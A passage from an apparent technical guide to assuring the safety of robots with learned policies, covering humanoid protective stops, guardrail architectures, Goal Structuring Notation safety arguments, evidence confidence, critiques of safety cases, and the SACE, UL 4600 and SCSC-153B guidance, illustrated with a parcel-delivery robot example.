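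The threshold for intervention is another compromise. The guard must intervene early enough to prevent harm, but not so readily that it causes harm, for instance by making the robot brake repeatedly when people are walking behind it. Developers therefore need evidence about false alarms as well as missed detections. Much of this is ordinary engineering evidence, which is why Bloomfield and colleagues assume that conventional software will carry out the recovery action.

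### When stopping is dangerous

Cutting the power makes conventional machines safe; most wheeled robots, for example, are held still by their brakes. A walking humanoid falls over because it needs power to keep its balance. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference the fail-passive gap.

The Siemens researchers built a protective stop for a Unitree G1 humanoid that moved small cubes in a work cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain and a safety controller detected people and triggered the stop. The researchers compared this design with a conventional Siemens emergency stop whose detection, evaluation and reaction together have 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, well below the limit for the highest performance level. The conventional design uses two electrical switches to cut the power, but the humanoid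 depends on its own balancing policy to bring it to a standstill, and that policy has no established failure rate.

A sudden halt can make matters worse because it may upset the robot's balance. If the stop signal arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step first. Ding and colleagues measured stopping times of 0.3 to 1 second and estimated a worst-case total response of about 1.1 seconds. That estimate appears to use the ordinary wireless delay. If the delay is instead 192 milliseconds, the limit after which the system treats the connection as lost, the total is about 1.27 seconds. In their tests of lost communication, the robot took up to 1.3 seconds to come to a standstill. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.32 metres in the additional 0.2 seconds.

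The robot stayed upright in all 12 of those tests. If the tests were independent, the robot could still fall in up to about 22% of stops, at 95% confidence. Humanoid developers therefore can't yet trust stopping as a backup action. They would do better to keep people out of the area where the robot could fall, with a barrier or a large enough separation distance.

### Harms that distance cannot prevent

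A robot can hand a patient the wrong medicine while moving slowly, keeping its distance and touching nobody, so speed limits and scanners that detect people would not prevent the mistake. A conventional safety function can still help if developers can express the hazard as a simple check. For example, the robot could keep its medicine drawer locked until a barcode reader had matched the packet to the prescription and the patient's wristband. This check would catch the wrong packet whatever action the policy selected, but it would not catch an error in the prescription.

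Checking a barcode can't prevent many harmful decisions. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that it isn't enough to train a robot's foundation model, a large network pretrained for a broad range of tasks, to behave safely. When the training fails, nothing stops a bad output from reaching the motors. A collision filter isn't enough either, because it can't detect when handing over a knife is dangerous.

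Their proposal has a monitoring layer that assesses risk and two gates that act on its findings. The decision gate checks a plan before the robot starts and can reject it or ask the user for clarification. The action gate checks movements as the robot makes them and enforces physical limits. In one of their examples, a child walks into the path of a household robot carrying a hot pan. A fixed rule against hot objects near children might make the robot freeze while holding the pan. With both gates, the robot could widen its clearance from 0.3 metres to 1 metre, slow down and put the pan somewhere further away.

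This position paper reports no experiments, so the pan example shows how the design should work but gives no evidence of how often it does. The argument for an independent action gate is convincing, and such a gate is close to what machine safety engineers already use. The decision gate is much less certain. It may need another foundation model to judge whether a plan is appropriate, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models from different companies can share training data and therefore make the same mistakes. A large model may also respond too slowly, and Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that a delay of a few milliseconds can make a correct intervention useless.

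The design also offers the least protection when the policy is hardest to inspect. A vision-language-action model may produce no plan for the decision gate to check. In Kim and colleagues' example of such a robot, safety relies mainly on the action gate and partly on signs that the model is uncertain. The action gate would probably not stop a model that was confident about the wrong medicine.

Researchers are also training filters that take their safety rules from written instructions. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), such filters reduced collisions over 50 test scenes per task, but collision rates stayed high on some grasping and wiping tasks when the filter relied on camera images. These filters are themselves learned, so their developers face the same problem they hoped to avoid with a conventional mechanism. Until someone can justify relying on such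 a filter, a developer whose robot might hand out medicine should add a specific check like the barcode reader, or remove medicine from the robot's tasks.

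## Goal-structured safety arguments

The parcel robot's learned planner decides where the robot waits, and no standard defines a test for a good waiting place. The developers must work out what would show that the planner chooses well enough, and then persuade someone who wasn't involved. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) lets them draw that reasoning as a diagram, with each claim leading down to the evidence for it.

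### From the top claim to the evidence

GSN has six main elements. A goal is a claim, drawn as a rectangle. A solution, drawn as a circle, refers to a piece of evidence. A strategy explains how several smaller goals together support the larger one above them. A context states what a claim covers, for example by pointing to the description of the operating domain. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and a justification explains why the author chose a particular claim or strategy. Arrows with solid heads show support, and arrows with hollow heads attach contexts, assumptions and justifications.

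Here is a small safety argument for the parcel robot, which has a conventional protective stop and a learned planner. A real argument would cover many more scenarios.

| Label | Element | Text | Attached to |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | The robot is acceptably safe to deliver parcels in the university building | Top claim |
| C1 | Context | Description of the operating domain | G1 |
| S1 | Strategy | Argument over each hazardous scenario | G1 |
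| C2 | Context | List of hazardous scenarios | S1 |
| A1 | Assumption | The list contains every credible scenario | S1 |
| G2 | Goal | The robot stops before it reaches a person in its path | S1 |
| Sn1 | Solution | Assessment report for the protective stop | G2 |
| G3 | Goal | The robot does not block an escape route | S1 |
| G4 | Goal | Wherever the planner chooses to wait, it leaves at least 1 metre of every escape route clear | G3 |
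| J1 | Justification | The building's fire officer chose the 1-metre minimum | G4 |
| Sn2 | Solution | Results of 20,000 simulated waits | G4 |

G2 concerns the conventional part of the robot, so one circle can refer to all the work done under ISO 13849-1. G3 concerns a learned decision and is too vague to test, so the developers have put a measurable claim, G4, underneath it.

The developers draw G2 and G3 under G1 to assert that if both are true, G1 is true. This inference depends heavily on A1. If the list omits a scenario, such as the robot following close behind people, evidence for G2 and G3 cannot make up for the omission. The developers would do better to turn A1 into a goal and support it, perhaps with an independent review of the list and a search through simulated runs for outcomes that nobody had predicted. If they have no support for it yet, they can mark the goal with a hollow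 diamond, which means "undeveloped".

According to the Safety-Critical Systems Club, the main benefit of Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is that it can help everyone involved understand the argument. A reader can point to the box they disagree with. For example, a fire officer who knows nothing about reinforcement learning can still object that 1 metre is too narrow for a wheelchair.

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) is a closely related notation whose claims, arguments and evidence correspond to GSN's goals, strategies and solutions. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) uses CAE and recommends building arguments from five standard kinds of step. Two of them appear in the parcel robot's argument, where splitting G1 into scenarios is "decomposition" and replacing the vague G3 with the measurable G4 is "concretion". The Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*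 describes claim trees, a simplified version of GSN. The choice between these notations matters little, and a developer can reasonably pick the one the assessor already reads.

### Reusing an argument

Many arguments repeat the same structure. Osborne and colleagues derived 29 safety requirements for their delivery robots. The arguments that the robots meet these requirements might differ only in the wording of the requirement and the name of the test report. GSN lets authors draw such an argument once, with placeholders in curly brackets, and keep the details in a separate table.

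An argument pattern is a general safety argument that people can adapt to different systems. It has symbols for branches that authors can repeat, leave out or choose between. SACE and AMLAS both supply patterns. The Safety-Critical Systems Club wants every pattern to come with a description of when it applies and what work remains after someone has filled it in. Authors can easily skip that part, because replacing "{hazard}" with "blocked escape route" takes seconds and makes the diagram look finished, even if nobody has asked whether the pattern's assumptions are true of the robot.

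### What 40,000 tests are worth

The parcel robot's argument does not justify trust in the simulator behind Sn2. An assurance claim point, drawn as a small black square on an arrow or element, can refer the reader to a separate confidence argument that gives this justification. Keeping the two arguments apart prevents discussion of confidence from cluttering the safety argument.

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) applies assurance claim points to a neural network that recognises pedestrians. It examines confidence in the context, the evidence and the reasoning that connects them. One weak point is the evidence that engineers have defined the network's possible inputs well enough, because nobody can fully describe what counts as a pedestrian. The paper suggests requiring the network to detect every obstacle, human or not. Changing the requirement in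 this way removes much of the doubt and may take less work than collecting more evidence for the original one.

Doubts about test data can also change what a good score means. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, warn that a single score such as recall, the share of people present that a detector finds, gives only a partial and indirect picture of the safety risk. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) developed a method to account for the uncertainty using Subjective Logic, a form of reasoning in which an opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty values that add up to 1.

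In an example of this approach, a detector passes 39,800 tests and fails 200, which gives a recall of 99.5% against a target of 98%. However, the testers may have labelled some images wrongly, and the images may not represent the conditions in which the detector will work. Allowing for these doubts lowers the estimated recall to 98.76% and its lower confidence bound to below the target.

The standard formulas explain the drop. With *r* passes and *s* failures, belief is *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief is *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2) and uncertainty is 2/(*r* + *s* + 2). The estimated recall is belief plus half the uncertainty. To allow for doubts about the data, the developers multiply belief and disbelief by their trust in it and add the remainder to uncertainty. A trust level of 98.5% reproduces the 98.76%.

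| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Estimated recall | Lower bound (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data taken at face value | 0.99495 | 0.00500 | 0.00005 | 99.50% | 99.4% |
| Data trusted at 98.5% | 0.98003 | 0.00492 | 0.01505 | 98.76% | 96.9% |

Because of a small doubt about the data, the 40,000 tests leave an uncertainty of 0.01505, about the same as 131 perfectly trustworthy tests would. Another million tests from the same source would leave the lower bound at about 96.9%, whereas raising the trust level to 99.3% would bring it back above 98%. The developers should therefore spend their money on checking labels and collecting images in other buildings.

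The calculation's weakness is that somebody has to choose the trust level, and a difference of less than one percentage point determines whether the detector passes. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* makes the same criticism of numerical confidence scores in general. The calculation is most useful for showing the developers which doubt to investigate. Even meeting the target wouldn't justify using the detector alone for the parcel robot's protective stop, since a detector with 98% recall still misses one person in fifty.

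### Looking for reasons to doubt

Version 3 of the GSN standard added dialectic arguments, in which people draw their objections into the diagram. A dashed arrow runs from the objection to whatever it challenges, and a cross marks anything it defeats.

Suppose the simulator used to produce Sn2 contains only closed doors, but people in the real building prop fire doors open with boxes. The planner might treat an open doorway as free floor and wait in it. The simulation results are still accurate, so a reviewer should challenge the arrow from Sn2 to G4, not Sn2 itself. If the reviewer marks the wrong element, nobody can tell which other parts of the argument are affected.

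This objection is an undercutting one, because it attacks the reasoning without showing that G4 is false. The Safety-Critical Systems Club gives the example of a driver who is travelling at 80 miles per hour and so seems to be breaking the speed limit, until it turns out that the road is private. A rebuttal would be direct evidence against G4, such as a trial log that shows the robot waiting in a doorway. (The club admits that its standard uses the two terms inconsistently.)

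The developers can respond by adding open doors to the simulator and running the tests again. They can also mark every fire door on the map as a no-waiting zone and have a conventional controller enforce it. The second response is better, because G4 would then depend much less on what the planner has learned. The developers can also leave an objection in the finished diagram as a doubt they have knowingly accepted.

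GSN permits this kind of challenge, but Bloomfield and Rushby require it. They call a reason for doubt a defeater, and they want developers to look for defeaters as systematically as they look for hazards and to record how they dealt with each one. Under their criterion, developers are justified in believing the top claim only if they have dealt with every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion.

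Bloomfield and Rushby also want each step to be deductive, which means that the smaller claims guarantee the larger one. For strategy S1, the developers would need evidence that the list of scenarios is complete and that a robot that is safe in each scenario separately is also safe when scenarios combine. For example, the planner might steer around a person correctly but end up blocking an exit, and tests that covered one scenario at a time would miss this. Developers of a learned policy can rarely guarantee either condition. Bloomfield and Rushby accept a weaker step where a deductive one seems impossible, if the developers acknowledge the gap and give it special attention.

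They judge evidence by asking how likely it would be if the claim were false. One measure they recommend comes from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim:

(*P*(*e*|*c*) − *P*(*e*|¬*c*)) / (*P*(*e*|*c*) + *P*(*e*|¬*c*))

Here *P*(*e*|*c*) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and *P*(*e*|¬*c*) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A result near 1 means strong evidence, one near 0 means weak evidence, and a negative one counts against the claim. Suppose a safe planner has a 0.99 probability of passing all 20,000 simulated waits. A planner that is unsafe only around open doors might have a 0.90 probability of passing when the simulated doors are closed, so the evidence scores 0.09/1.89, or about 0.05. If the simulated doors were open and that probability fell to 0.05, passing the same number of runs would score about 0.90.

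These probabilities are guesses, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise developers to settle for "low", "medium" or "high". Asking the question in this rough form still helps developers find tests that an unsafe robot would also pass, but it doesn't determine when they can stop looking for objections. The Safety-Critical Systems Club points out that someone can always think of another undercutting objection in theory, and the word "credible" in Bloomfield and Rushby's criterion leaves the decision to stop to human judgement.

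### Safety cases for AI systems

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, offer safety case templates for AI in general, including generative models and software agents. They give several reasons why older safety cases fit such systems badly. Developers discover what a model can do after training it, instead of specifying this beforehand. They often have no agreed right answers to test it against. An outside supplier may also change its model without notice.

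That last problem would be serious for a robot that uses a supplier's vision-language-action model over a network. After an overnight update, every test report in the safety case would describe a model that is no longer in use. Installing a fixed version on the robot avoids this, but the tests must still be repeated whenever the developers choose to update it. One of the paper's four argument patterns addresses such updates. The others address evaluations that uncover new behaviour, comparisons of risk where no right answer exists, and thresholds for accepting risk.

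People already do many of the same jobs as robots, so a developer could use the comparative pattern to argue that the parcel robot is no more dangerous than a human courier. However, Lee and colleagues note that many of the human or automated systems that serve as baselines were never formally certified. Few universities know how often their couriers knock someone over. Comparing accident rates can also hide differences in behaviour. For example, a robot that has stopped in front of an exit might stay there when the fire alarm sounds, whereas a courier would move.

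Lee and colleagues also discuss inability arguments, in which developers claim that a system is not capable of a certain harm. These arguments are hard to sustain for a language model because new prompts can bring out abilities that earlier tests missed. Robot developers are better placed to make them because hardware also limits what a robot can do. If the motor is too weak to drive the robot at a harmful speed, no change in the learned policy can make it go that fast, although the robot could still block an exit.

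The paper illustrates its approach with an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders, so it provides no evidence about machines that can injure people. Its most useful proposal for robots is to connect claims to live measurements. The parcel robot's developers could link G4 to a log of where each robot waits, and reopen the argument as soon as one leaves less than a metre.

### Paperwork, bias and missing evidence

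On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official Nimrod Review, led by Haddon-Cave, reported in 2009 that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards in the case "open" and 30% "unclassified". The critical fire hazard was among them, according to Parallel Project Training's summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

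The people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. The Haddon-Cave Review, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, concludes that writing the safety case had become a box-ticking exercise. A parcel robot that has made 500 deliveries without incident could easily encourage the same attitude.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep safety cases and reform them. His review, summarised in Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, proposed shorter "Risk Cases" that the responsible organisation would write itself, in plain language and in proportion to the danger. GSN might have helped a little, since the open hazards would have appeared as undeveloped goals. But BAE Systems had already labelled them "open", and the aircraft kept flying. A clearer diagram helps little unless somebody has the authority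 to withhold approval while important goals remain undeveloped.

Another objection is that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find what they are looking for. This objection is associated with Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA and criticised safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), an exchange on the System Safety mailing list, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's concern that regulators, who should act as adversaries, may adopt the mindset of the people who present the evidence. Peter Ladkin asked in reply why the engineers who check civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from the same bias. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another post to the list, reports that assessors work the same way in civil aviation and under safety-case regimes, with no sign of systematic bias.

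Those replies are the impressions of people in the field, and bias is hard to spot in colleagues one respects. Still, they make it plausible that the problem isn't limited to safety cases. An assessor using a checklist can also want a product to pass. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins dismiss some criticisms of safety cases, such as the idea that developers only ever write them at the end of a project, but accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible. Hawkins also helped write SACE, so this concession comes from someone with a stake in the method. The best available defence against this bias is a countercase, Bloomfield and Rushby's term for an argument for the opposite of the top claim. For the parcel robot, a separate team would try to show that it is not acceptably safe, with enough time to run its own tests.

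The hardest objection to answer is the lack of evidence that safety cases work. Sujan et al. (2016) cite studies that found evidence lacking for their use as a tool of regulatory oversight. In a review for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) collected twelve examples of safety cases in use and examined the methods for evaluating them. Habli and colleagues cite the same team's follow-up report, *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017), for the many benefits that supporters claim, but such claims are much weaker evidence than a measured fall in accidents.

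Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson's *Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a bold statement. The comparison is weak evidence either way, because offshore drilling would be dangerous under any system of regulation. A fair test would compare similar machines with and without safety cases, and it would need a very large sample. If robots injured someone once per 1,000 robot-years of operation and safety cases halved that rate, researchers would need about 47,000 robot-years in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

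Habli and colleagues reply that nobody has established the effectiveness of most other safety activities either. This is true, and it applies to the measures in IEC 61508 as much as to GSN. It is a good argument against replacing safety cases with a checklist, but it gives little help to a small company deciding whether a safety case is worth several months of an engineer's time. For now, that company has to rely on judgement.

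### When to write one, and how to check it

*Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, a NASA report, observes that standards essentially specify only the evidence to produce, while an assurance case adds an explicit argument. The argument can make an assurance case easier to tailor to an unusual system and quicker to adapt to new techniques. Developers gain most from an assurance case where no standard applies or the design is new, as is true for most learned decisions. A robot whose conventional safeguards deal with all of its serious hazards may need only a page or two of argument.

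The method also works better on narrow problems. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* mentions earlier research that produced a convincing argument for a simple learned function using a simple model. For harder cases, the paper recommends restricting the conditions in which the system operates. If the parcel robot's developers can't defend G4 for the whole building, they could defend it for one floor with wide corridors and start there.

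A reviewer should first check that the argument is complete enough to criticise. A common fault is to support a broad claim with a distant fact and omit the reasoning that connects them. The Safety-Critical Systems Club gives the example of an industrial press that is supposedly safe because a cage surrounds its motor, with no mention of the hazard that the cage prevents. For a learned policy, the equivalent would be to support "the robot is safe" directly with "the developers trained the policy for 10 million episodes". Authors also sometimes hide a claim inside a strategy, where nobody has to support it.

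The reviewer can then ask whether the evidence is strong enough. The club lists six things to consider, illustrated here with possible faults in the parcel robot's argument.

| Consideration | Possible fault |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The claim concerns the whole building, but the tests covered only the ground floor |
| Dependency | The simulator and the physical trial used the same faulty map |
| Definition | The claim is limited to times when the building is almost empty |
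| Directness | The evidence describes how carefully the team trained the planner and omits where it waits |
| Relevance | The team retrained the planner after the tests |
| Robustness | In its worst run, the planner left exactly 1 metre clear |

Finally, the reviewer has to open the files and confirm that the evidence exists and supports the claim above it. For a learned policy, this includes comparing the version in the test report with the one installed on the robot. Two versions can have the same code and differ only in their trained parameters, so the reviewer should ask for a digital fingerprint of the parameter file as well as the software version number.

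## Guidance for assuring a whole autonomous robot

A GSN diagram shows how the claims about a robot fit together, but whoever draws it still has to decide which claims to make. Three documents help with that decision for the robot as a whole. SACE, from the University of York, is a sequence of activities with an argument pattern for each stage. UL 4600, an American standard, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle must address. SCSC-153B, from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, lists objectives mainly for autonomous systems that use machine learning.

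All three build on ordinary safety engineering and focus on what changes when nobody is operating the machine. For example, Hawkins and colleagues want developers to describe the robot's surroundings more systematically, because no operator will be there to deal with surprises.

### SACE from operating context to design

SACE has eight stages and 31 activities, which developers repeat as they learn more about the design. They start with the operating context by defining what the robot does on its own. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, an office delivery robot cannot load or unload packages, so a person must load them safely. Its developers don't have to show that it can lift a package, but they should consider what happens if someone leaves one sticking out over the side.

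The developers then describe the operating domain and list the scenarios that could occur there, such as the robot and a person approaching the same corner from different directions. In a busy building, this list will never be complete. Any missing scenario is a safety risk because the robot may meet it and nobody has assessed it. A narrower domain, such as the same corridors except during lecture changeovers, leaves fewer gaps.

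In the second stage, the developers analyse the robot's decisions and identify the hazardous scenarios. They then write the safe operating concept, which specifies how the robot must behave to be sufficiently safe. It defines "sufficiently safe" and sets out safety requirements for the whole robot and, if necessary, one or more reduced operating domains.

The requirements describe behaviour that someone could observe from outside the robot. The safe operating concept can include "The robot shall stop before it reaches a person", but it shouldn't set a minimum braking force, because the designers might prefer a lower speed to stronger brakes. Hawkins and colleagues suggest sentence templates that separate the robot's state, the triggering event and the required response. One of their examples requires a moving robot to sound a warning when a person is present. The template makes the sentence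 clear, but the developers still have to define "present". If it means anywhere in the corridor, the parcel robot will sound the warning so often that people will learn to ignore it.

A reduced operating domain adds restrictions that apply under certain conditions, often after a fault. Suppose the parcel robot's long-range sensor fails and the remaining one can detect people only up to 2 metres away. The earlier stopping calculation allows a speed of 0.91 metres per second at that distance, before margins, so the robot could finish its journey more slowly instead of stopping in the middle of a corridor. The developers could also reduce what the robot does on its own, for example by making it follow a fixed route back to its base, either instead of reducing the domain or in addition to it.

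Each reduced domain needs its own evidence. The robot must detect that the sensor has failed, and the slower speed must not create new hazards. A policy that learned to cross busy junctions at 1.2 metres per second might misjudge the gaps between people when a separate controller slows it down.

SACE does not define "sufficiently safe". Hawkins and colleagues treat the definition as an input from legal and ethical work outside their guidance, and describe the difficulty of agreeing on one for cars. The UK Law Commission asked the public whether a self-driving car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, or safer than the average driver. No option won a majority. The university would have to settle a similar question for its parcel robot before anyone could finish the safe operating concept.

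The next three stages turn the concept into a design. Developers break each requirement down into requirements for the robot's parts, and explain why meeting those would satisfy the original. At 1.2 metres per second, the parcel robot needs 2.6 metres to stop before it reaches an approaching person. The scanner must therefore detect people at least that far away, the controller must react within 0.3 seconds, and the brakes must slow the robot at 1.5 metres per second squared. The calculation also assumes that people walk no faster than 1.6 metres per second. No component can ensure this, so the developers must record the assumption and check it in the building. If the scanner they buy has a range of only 2 metres, they must change the design and break down the requirements again.

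In the design stage, developers consider robustness to unexpected surroundings, tolerance of the robot's own faults, and runtime monitoring. Redundant parts should fail in different ways, so a second identical laser scanner adds little protection against collisions with glass walls. Hawkins and colleagues also suggest monitoring trends, since a gradual decline in performance can warn of unsafe behaviour. For example, a parcel robot that brakes later each week may need maintenance to prevent a collision.

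In the sixth stage, developers look for dangerous failures that the chosen design could introduce even if it meets every requirement. SACE adds "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible" to the usual HAZOP prompts. For example, a person detector might miss someone every few frames, or report that they are 3 metres away when they are 1 metre away. The second error is harder to catch because the reading looks normal. If the developers add another sensor to address it, they must repeat the analysis, since the new sensor can also fail.

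### When the robot leaves its operating domain

SACE's seventh stage concerns a robot that is still operating autonomously outside its intended domain. This can happen when conditions change suddenly, the robot doesn't recognise the boundary in time, or nobody is available to take over. The boundary may also be vague. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a farm robot that can work in rain but not snow and cannot tell when sleet has become snow. "Dense crowd" would be just as vague for a parcel robot whose domain excludes crowds.

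The robot needs a boundary it can measure, so it may have to measure something else in place of the real condition. One car in the guidance judges rainfall by the setting of its automatic wipers, which is acceptable because they switch to fast before the rain reaches the limit of the domain. Similarly, the parcel robot could count the people within 5 metres. If its developers have shown that it is safe among up to ten people, they might set the limit at a count of seven, because people at the front of a crowd hide those behind them.

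Physical boundaries need margins too. Suppose the domain ends at the main entrance and the robot knows its position to within 0.5 metres. It travels 0.36 metres while reacting and 0.48 metres while braking, so it should begin its stop 1.34 metres before the entrance. Otherwise it could end up in the street while its map still shows it indoors.

A robot near a boundary can also switch rapidly between "inside" and "outside". If the count of people alternates between seven and eight, the parcel robot might keep stopping and starting in front of them. Its developers could make it leave normal operation at eight people and resume only after the count has stayed below five for 30 seconds. SACE covers approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside and re-entering. For each of these four situations, the developers consider three kinds of error, which gives 12 combinations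 to examine: the robot might recognise the boundary at the wrong time, recognise it wrongly, or keep its conclusion for too long or too short a time.

The developers also model the robot's transitions between four states, defined by whether it is operating autonomously and whether it is inside its domain. The guidance assesses all 12 possible transitions. For example, a robot should never start operating autonomously outside its domain. Some other assessments are too optimistic to copy. The guidance says that ending autonomous operation outside the domain "should be safe", but a parcel robot that shuts down in an escape route during an evacuation creates a new hazard.

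The minimum risk strategy defines what the robot should do instead. Often the robot should return to its domain. For example, a submersible that has gone too deep can rise. The parcel robot can't make a crowd disperse, so it might pull into a marked bay, wait and alert staff. A conventional controller should carry out this strategy if possible, because a learned policy's behaviour is least predictable in conditions its training didn't cover.

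Handing control to a person is another option, but it takes time. Hawkins and colleagues mention research in which human drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering of an autonomous car. At 1.2 metres per second, the parcel robot would travel 42 metres in that time. A remote operator might also have an incomplete view, lack recent practice, or be unsure whether they or the robot is in control. The robot therefore has to remain safe until the operator is ready.

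### Verification and the limits of SACE

The July 2026 update to SACE mainly changed the eighth stage, verification. Developers choose an overall strategy, write a plan that justifies each activity, and keep a log of their work and any problems. The plan must justify how well the tests cover the safety requirements, the features of the domain and their combinations, the scenarios, and rare but dangerous events. For the parcel robot, developers must therefore test a wet floor and a blind corner together as well as separately.

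Hawkins and colleagues advise using formal verification cautiously and combining it with testing. A proof covers every state in a model, but somebody must show that the model represents the robot and the building well enough. Tests on the real robot mostly avoid this problem but can cover only a small sample of what might happen.

SACE covers only part of the assurance process. It relies on developers already having a system safety process, which a start-up with good machine learning engineers may lack. It covers work before deployment, but not how to manage incidents, maintenance or retraining afterwards. It also focuses on a single robot, while some problems arise only when several robots operate together. For example, twenty parcel robots could each choose a reasonable place to wait and together block a corridor. SACE leaves the assurance of components, including trained models, to other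 guidance such as AMLAS.

### UL 4600 and its prompts

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), better known as UL 4600, requires a safety case for the "item", which is the autonomous vehicle and anything else its safety depends on. If the parcel robot's safety depends on the building's Wi-Fi, a map server and a weekly inspection, the safety case must cover those as well.

The standard's most distinctive feature is its long lists of prompts, which are topics that developers must address in the safety case. They may exclude a topic from the operating domain, but they must then argue that the exclusion doesn't create an unacceptable risk. UL gives the example of a vehicle whose domain excludes snow. Unexpected snow could still fall during a journey, so the developers must show that the vehicle can stop in its lane and that such stops will be rare enough for the added risk to be acceptable.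 The parcel robot's developers would need a similar argument if they excluded crowds.

Prompts are useful because people tend to analyse only the hazards they have already thought of. The prompts cover inaccurate sensor data, flawed simulations, misuse, maintenance and many other topics. UL says the lists are not exhaustive and the requirements are necessary but may not be sufficient, so a developer who answers every prompt can still miss a hazard.

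UL 4600 also links the safety case to what happens in service. According to Adler and Klaes, it already includes the idea of attaching safety performance indicators to parts of an assurance case. Such an indicator is a measurement that can show whether a claim still holds, so the team can discover that the argument is wrong before anyone is hurt. Suppose the safety case assumes that the parcel robot meets an excluded crowd at most once in 1,000 deliveries. If it meets six in the first 2,000, the developers should doubt the assumption, because six or more would occur only about 2% of the time if the true rate were one in 1,000.

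UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) explains that conformance to the standard requires both self-assessment and independent assessment. According to *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), UL 4600 describes its content as criteria for judging whether a safety case is acceptable. But UL says the standard doesn't set acceptable risk levels or define pass/fail criteria for safety.

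*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that the author of the safety case must therefore define what "safe" means. However, the standard does direct attention to the total risk and highly recommends adding up the individual risks. If the parcel robot has 40 hazardous scenarios and each injures someone once in 100,000 deliveries, each may look negligible, but together they would injure someone about once in 2,500 deliveries.

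The standard fits road vehicles better than other robots. In the first edition, *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), UL used light road vehicles as the concrete example and did not specifically try to include extensive prompts for other applications. UL says the standard can also apply to drones and to mining, farming and maintenance products, and expects future product standards to adapt it for specialised uses. Many prompts would suit a parcel robot that drives itself around a building, but fewer would suit a fixed arm that folds laundry, because it isn't a vehicle.

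UL 4600 also excludes the question of whether a human supervisor can keep the system safe. If the parcel robot is designed to give an operator ten seconds' warning before handing over, the standard covers whether it does so, but not whether ten seconds is enough. SACE's material on handover is more useful for that second question.

The third edition, published in March 2023, is still current. It added trucking examples, but a small robot company would probably benefit more from a complete example safety case. One may be coming. Product Safety Letter (2026) lists a proposal dated 27 February 2026 on an "open autonomy safety case", and the US Consumer Product Safety Commission announced a committee meeting for 23 April to discuss proposals, including an annex with an example safety case. The third edition doesn't include this annex, so developers can't rely on it yet.

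### SCSC-153B and reinforcement learning

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (2022) organised SCSC-153B around objectives, which are statements that developers should show to be true of their system. The objectives are grouped into three levels. The computation level covers an individual trained model and its software and hardware. The autonomy architecture level covers how the rest of the system tolerates that model's errors. The platform level covers how the complete robot should behave towards people and its surroundings.

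For the parcel robot, the learned route planner would be a computation, and a check that rejects routes through fire exits would be part of the architecture. One platform-level objective is that developers have defined acceptably safe behaviour. Each objective comes with an explanation of why it matters and examples of how to satisfy it at least in part. Developers may use other methods, reorganise the objectives, or argue that an objective needs only superficial treatment. They must explain how they interpreted words such as "appropriate" and "suitable".

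This edition added information on reinforcement learning. An earlier objective required systems to tolerate inputs inconsistent with their "training, test and verification data", which implied supervised learning from a data set. A policy trained by reinforcement learning may have no such data set, because it learns from the results of its own actions. The club therefore changed the wording to "training inputs". Suppose the parcel robot's policy trained in simulated corridors and the real building has a mirrored wall. Its developers could check whether the policy treats reflections as people, and show that a conventional safeguard protects real people even if it does. The new wording makes the objective apply to the policy but doesn't define how different an input must be to count as inconsistent.

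SCSC-153B also discusses how to adjust the work to the level of risk, but it illustrates this only for the computation objectives, with two levels. Developers have to work out for themselves how much more evidence a heavy warehouse robot needs than a light parcel robot.

The club compared SCSC-153B with other guidance, including UL 4600, AMLAS and the OECD's principles on AI, to check whether it covers the same topics and to justify any omissions. A company that already has evidence for UL 4600 could use the published comparisons to find where it can reuse that evidence. In February 2024 the club moved the comparisons to a separate document, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2024), and stated that it wouldn't update them. The comparison with UL 4600 predates UL 4600's second and third editions, so developers should check any match against the current text.

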